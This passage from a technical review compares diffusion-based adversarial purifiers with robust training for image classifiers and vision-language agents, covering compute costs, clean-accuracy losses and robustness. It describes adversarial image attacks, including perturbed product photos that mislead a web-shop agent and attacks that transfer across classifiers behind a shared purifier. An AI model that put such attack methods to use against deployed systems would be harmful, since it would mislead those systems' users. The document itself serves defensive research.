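They argue that the shared classifier can't explain their attack's success, because attacks built on the blurring filter used the same classifier and mostly failed against diffusion purifiers. This shows that sharing a classifier isn't enough for an attack to succeed, but not that their attack would have worked without it. At the same budget, PGD attacks transferred between undefended classifiers of different designs only 2.8% of the time, and the best specialised attack did so 14.3% of the time.

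An attack on a purified system might make the purifier produce an image that really looks like something else, in which case all twenty classifiers would probably get it wrong. Or it might make the purifier pass on a pattern that fools one particular classifier, and the other nineteen might be fine. Kassis and colleagues' theorem allows either. Li and colleagues' work gives a hint that one attack could fool many classifiers, which is the more worrying case. Their purifier, ADBM, protected classifiers that had played no part in its training, and they suspect this is because attacks on different classifiers resemble each other. If so, the resemblance would also help attackers. Researchers could settle the question with a simple experiment, building attacks on one classifier behind a purifier and testing them on other classifiers behind the same purifier.

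Attackers could reuse the same preparation against different classifiers, even if no single image fools all of them. Researchers took about three years to work out how to compute accurate gradients through DiffPure, but the code is now public and works with any classifier placed behind the purifier.

Adversarially trained classifiers seem to share fewer weaknesses than purifiers do. Attacks that Wang, Zheng and colleagues built on one robust ImageNet classifier succeeded against others 5.8% of the time on average, while attacks built directly on each network succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time. The comparison with purifiers is uneven because every classifier here was different. Shared robust encoders do worse. In a version of LLaVA, attacks built on the FARE encoder succeeded 11.6% of the time against SimCLIP, a similar robust encoder, nearly as often as attacks built on SimCLIP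 itself (12.8%). Training a robust encoder once and reusing it therefore carries some of the same risk as sharing a purifier.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend choosing defences whose weaknesses differ. They did not test whether attacks on purifiers carry over to adversarially trained networks. If these attacks don't carry over, a company could put a shared purifier in front of most of its classifiers and adversarially train the few whose failure would do the most damage.

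## What purification costs at run time and on clean inputs

A company that shares one purifier among its classifiers avoids repeated training runs, but it has to run the purifier on every input, most of which nobody has attacked. Purification takes computing time and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, a loss known as the clean cost.

### Steps, draws and tiles

The computing time for a diffusion purifier is a product of five numbers:

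GPU time = inputs × draws per input × tiles per draw × denoising steps × time per step.

A draw is one random purification of an input, and systems that use a majority vote need several. A diffusion model works at a fixed image size, so a larger image has to be shrunk or cut into tiles. Draws and tiles can run in parallel on extra GPUs, which reduces the waiting time but not the total computation. Denoising steps have to run in sequence because each one starts from the result of the previous step.

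More noise takes more steps to remove. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that DiffPure took 5.52 seconds per ImageNet photograph at a noise level of t = 0.05, 11.06 seconds at 0.10 and 17.07 seconds at 0.15, using about 7 GB of memory.

Other teams' timings for DiffPure on ImageNet are very different. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, measured 4.13 seconds on an H100 GPU. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 8.98 seconds on an older A100, and Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, give about 53 seconds. That is a thirteenfold range for one method, presumably because of differences in hardware, software and settings. Speeds are therefore only comparable within a single test, such as this one by Nguyen and colleagues:

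| Purifier | Denoising steps | Runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, one run | 200 | 1 | 15.88 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight runs | 620 | 8 | 46.98 |
| NADD | 29 | 1 | 1.08 |

(Lee and Kim's own purifier cleans each image several times in a row.)

The paper describes NADD as 47 times as fast as the best earlier method, but the table gives about 43 times, and only against the eight-run purifier. DiffPure takes 3.8 times as long as NADD because it uses more steps. Each step takes about 0.04 seconds in both methods.

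### Purifying in one step

Instead of removing a little noise at a time, a consistency model learns to jump from any noise level straight to the clean image. Developers usually make one by distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one:

1. Add noise to a training image.
2. Use the existing diffusion model to remove part of that noise.
3. Have the new model predict the clean image from both versions, and adjust it until the two predictions agree.

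At the lowest noise level, where there is almost no noise, the new model has to return its input unchanged. That fixes the right answer at that level, and step 3 passes it up from each level to the next.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) applies this idea to purification. It notes that distilled models can generate an image in 2 to 4 passes through the network. Distillation takes much less computation with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

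DBLP takes a similar approach. During distillation, Huang and colleagues attack each training image and teach the model to return the clean version. They also guide the purifier with object edges extracted from the input image, because a purifier with so few steps tends to lose fine detail. In their timings, DBLP takes about 0.2 seconds per image, the 2024 one-step purifier 0.8, GDMP 43 and DiffPure 53.

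DBLP's clean cost is also small. An undefended ResNet-50 was 80.55% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 78.2% behind DBLP and 68.22% behind DiffPure.

DBLP's robustness figures are less convincing. With a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 75.6% against 100 steps of PGD and 74.8% against AutoAttack, only about 3 points below clean accuracy. When Sun and colleagues attacked DiffPure with gradients that passed through the purifier, using the same classifier design and budget, accuracy fell from 68.23% to 30.34%. DBLP's small loss may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack. Its accuracy was 63.0% against Diff-PGD, an attack with a budget of 8/255 that uses a diffusion model to make its changes look natural. DBLP isn't attack-agnostic, since its 20,000 training steps used PGD attacks on a ResNet-50.

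NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure, then pulls the image back towards a random point close to the original input while it removes the noise. Nguyen and colleagues gave it a harder test, attacking the purifier and classifier together with full gradients averaged over 20 random runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 with NADD kept 59.52% accuracy against PGD and 71.09% against AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.01% against PGD and 63.38% against AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network therefore did better against the stronger attack on each, with 63.38% to NADD's 59.52%.

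On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD had 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% under AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record for both purification and adversarial training. But the DBLP paper lists 77.00% clean and 57.70% robust accuracy at the same budget for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a much larger network than NADD's ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's mechanism for future research.

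Faster purifiers are also easier to attack because the attacker has fewer denoising steps to compute gradients through. This should make their test results more reliable than DiffPure's first results.

### Purifiers in front of an AI agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested purifiers on the kind of input that AI agents handle. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, for two tasks. In TextVQA, it answered questions about text in photographs. In a simulated web shop, it chose one of five products from a page of 960 × 540 pixels.

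The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise where the model attends most and less elsewhere. Its original version shrinks every image to 256 × 256 pixels, the input size of its diffusion model. The team also ran it at native resolution by cutting the image into overlapping tiles of that size, and made a version with 4 denoising steps instead of 200. SSNI, by Sun and colleagues, estimates a suitable noise level for each input. DiffCAP adds noise until the image's embedding meets a stopping rule.

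| Purifier | Clean cost, TextVQA | Clean cost, web shop | Seconds per draw, web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, image shrunk | 35.7 points | 16.5 points | 0.29 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps, native resolution | 11.4 points | 3.0 points | 45.57 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, native resolution | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.05 |
| SSNI, native resolution | 2.8 points | 2.5 points | 12.35 |
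| DiffCAP, native resolution | −0.8 points | 1.0 point | 0.57 |

Shrinking a photograph makes small text unreadable, even if nobody has attacked the image. This hardly matters for a classifier that only has to recognise a dog, which may be why earlier tests of purifiers missed the problem. On 1,000 further questions, shrinking lowered the score by 41.5 points, while the 4-step version at native resolution lowered it by 5.9.

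On clean TextVQA inputs, the 200-step version loses 11.4 points and the 4-step version loses 10.8, both averaged over single draws. The 4-step version's loss falls to 4.0 points only when the team takes a vote over 20 draws, so that figure is not comparable with the 11.4. Each draw on a TextVQA photograph takes 1.41 seconds, so the vote requires about 28 seconds of GPU time per question.

The small loss on clean TextVQA inputs also didn't carry over to a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shrinking the images lowered its score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the 4-step version at native resolution, which implies a loss of about 26.5 points for the 4-step version. On web-shop pages, the same purifier lowered the model's score by only 2.5 points.

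In the web shop attacks, the team altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value, eight times the usual limit. People could see the changes but still recognised the products. The attacks in the "unaware" column were optimised to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because websites often process uploaded pictures. The "aware" column gives accuracy against attackers who also computed gradients through the defence.

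| Defence | Clean cost | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 points | 85.0% | 57.5% |
| The same, with more noise outside the attended parts | 5.3 points | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level (0.2) | 4.0 points | 83.3% | 50.8% |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 31.7% | 10.0% |
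| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Fewer brightness levels (3 bits) | 3.0 points | 40.0% | Not tested |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 points | 68.3% | Not tested |

The fairest comparison is between defences that lower accuracy on clean inputs by the same amount. Among those that lowered it by about 3 points, the 4-step purifier kept 85.0% accuracy under attack and the simple transformations kept at most 40.0%. On a separate set of 273 pages, with a wider set of attacks, the figures were 83.2% and 44.0%. On the second model, they were 78.3% and 28.3%. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

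The results against aware attackers are less certain. They come from 60 pages, or 20 for SSNI and DiffCAP, so the 57.5% could be off by about 12 points. They are also upper limits, because a longer attack might succeed more often. Running the attack three times as long on 20 pages, with an added restart, lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for the 4-step purifier and 15 points for the one with a fixed noise level. This longer test did not include the most robust purifier, at 80.8%.

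### The clean cost of robust training

Robust training can also make a model worse at reading text. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) compared both kinds of defence on LLaVA, another vision-language model. VQAv2 contains general questions about images. The attack budget in the last column is 4/255.

| Defence | TextVQA, clean | VQAv2, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.61% | 76.40% | 10.92% |
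| R-LLaVA-G, robustly trained | 25.26% | 68.54% | 14.94% |
| AdPO, robustly trained | 35.50% | 73.60% | 17.60% |
| F3, a purifier based on added noise | 31.58% | 68.24% | 21.20% |
| SmoothShift | 45.78% | 75.71% | 42.42% |

R-LLaVA-G loses 23 points on questions about text and 8 points on general questions, so robust training doesn't necessarily preserve clean accuracy better than a purifier does. On CIFAR-10, however, the best adversarially trained network has lost only about one point of clean accuracy.

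SmoothShift needs no retraining and no extra network. It blurs the image slightly by averaging neighbouring pixels, then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a small random amount. LLaVA's image encoder processes images in square patches 14 pixels wide, and an attack depends on where its changes fall within each patch. In one example, shifting the attacked image by 3 pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 pixels, a whole patch, did not.

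The attacks in the table were built without knowledge of SmoothShift, so the 42.42% is little evidence of how the defence performs against attackers who know about it. When Chen and colleagues computed gradients through the defence, accuracy fell but stayed above the undefended model's.

Whether a clean cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. In the agent study, TextVQA attacks with a budget of 8/255 left the undefended model with 22.8% accuracy, and the 4-step purifier raised this to 87.6%, a gain of 64.8 points. Its clean cost was 4.0 points. If all mistakes were equally bad, the purifier would improve overall accuracy only when the share of attacked images exceeded

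4.0 / (4.0 + 64.8) = 5.8%.

For the version that shrinks images, the threshold would be more than a third, even if it stopped attacks equally well. However, a mistake chosen by an attacker can do much more harm than a random one. Losing 4 points of accuracy on clean inputs to stop one attack in a thousand might be acceptable for a payment system, but probably not for a photo album.

### When the saving on training runs out

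Suppose that buying a purifier instead of training robust classifiers saves 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million GPU-seconds. The 4-step purifier takes 1.05 seconds per draw on a web-shop page, and the agent study combined 4 draws, so each page takes 4.2 GPU-seconds. The saving is gone after

3,600,000 / 4.2 ≈ 860,000 inputs.

This assumes that training and purification use equally fast and equally expensive hardware. The result depends heavily on the purifier:

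| Purifier | GPU-seconds per input | Inputs that use up 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DBLP, 1 draw | 0.2 | 18 million |
| NADD, 1 draw | 1.08 | 3.3 million |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, 4 draws on a web page | 4.2 | 860,000 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, 20 draws on a TextVQA photo | 28 | 130,000 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps, 4 draws on a web page | 182 | 20,000 |

A service that receives a million inputs a day would quickly exceed these totals, because at 4.2 seconds per input it would keep about 49 GPUs running around the clock.

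The next table shows which option uses less compute for different numbers of classifiers and levels of traffic, assuming that robust training takes 50 extra GPU-hours per classifier. At that rate, twenty classifiers need the same 1,000 hours.

| Total inputs before the classifiers are replaced | GPU-hours for purification | 1 classifier (50 hours) | 20 classifiers (1,000 hours) | 100 classifiers (5,000 hours) |
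|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | Purifier | Purifier | Purifier |
| 100,000 | 117 | Training | Purifier | Purifier |
| 1 million | 1,167 | Training | Training, narrowly | Purifier |
| 10 million | 11,667 | Training | Training | Training |

Adding classifiers favours the purifier only if total traffic stays the same. If each new classifier brings its own inputs, the training saved and the purification needed grow together, and purification outweighs the saving after about 43,000 inputs per classifier, however many classifiers there are. The company benefits most when many classifiers examine the same input. For example, a website could purify each uploaded photo once, then run its violence, nudity, fraud and copyright classifiers on that copy.

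The number of inputs at which purification has used as much GPU time as robust training also depends on the size of the classifiers. The small networks in the 2024 design benchmark took about 5.5 GPU-hours each to train robustly, so twenty of them would take 110 GPU-hours. The 4-step purifier would use that much after about 94,000 inputs. If each classifier took 1,500 GPU-hours, as one of the largest CIFAR-10 networks did, the purifier would reach the training total after about 26 million inputs.

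These comparisons hold only if both options are equally robust. That hasn't been shown for the figures above, because nobody has tested the 4-step purifier and an adversarially trained agent on the same pages. If the purifier costs less but stops fewer attacks, it may not be the cheaper way to reach a given level of security. The figure of 18 million inputs for DBLP is the least certain, because weak attacks may have inflated DBLP's robustness scores.

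### What "works with any classifier" requires

A purifier outputs an ordinary image, so any image classifier can accept it. As with DiffPure, though, each kind of data normally needs its own generative model. One model can sometimes work on related images. Huang and colleagues used weights trained on ImageNet to purify photographs of faces, and three face-recognition networks then kept between 82.4% and 98.8% accuracy under a 10-step attack.

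The purifier also has to preserve the details the classifier uses, which often means running at native resolution and takes more computation. Covering a web-shop page takes about 15 tiles, which raises the 4-step purifier's time per draw from 0.29 to 1.05 seconds. Purifying only the important part of the page doesn't reduce the harm to performance on clean pages, because the purifier damages the same product photos that the agent needs and the attacker alters.

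Someone must then choose the noise level. The agent study tried several fixed levels on web-shop pages against unaware attackers:

| Noise level | Clean cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 point | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 83.3% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 83.3% |

The best noise level also varies between images. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a classifier labelled a picture of a dog as a frog after purification at DiffPure's usual noise level, but as a dog after purification with less noise. SSNI tries to choose the best level for each image by measuring how far the image is from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.71% to 93.29% and left its robust accuracy almost unchanged. On ImageNet, it increased the time per image from 8.98 to 14.44 seconds.

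Choosing the noise level automatically with SSNI failed on the web-shop pages. Its estimates were almost the same for attacked and clean photos, apparently because the attacks' smooth, visible changes looked like normal content. A fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean photos by the same amount kept 75.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.7% for SSNI.

Newer purifiers have more settings to choose. NADD has to stop pulling the image towards the original before purification ends, or it rebuilds the attack, and the best stopping point differs between l2 and l∞ attacks. In TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, changing the weight given to fine detail raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.28% to 93.09%. TARO also adjusts each image repeatedly, which makes it slower.

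Even a well-tuned purifier protects some classifiers much better than others. Under the Diff-PGD attack, accuracy with DBLP was 63.0% for the ResNet-50 used to train DBLP, 58.3% for a Swin transformer and only 38.2% for a plain vision transformer. A company with twenty classifiers can skip twenty training runs, but it still has to test the purifier with each classifier.
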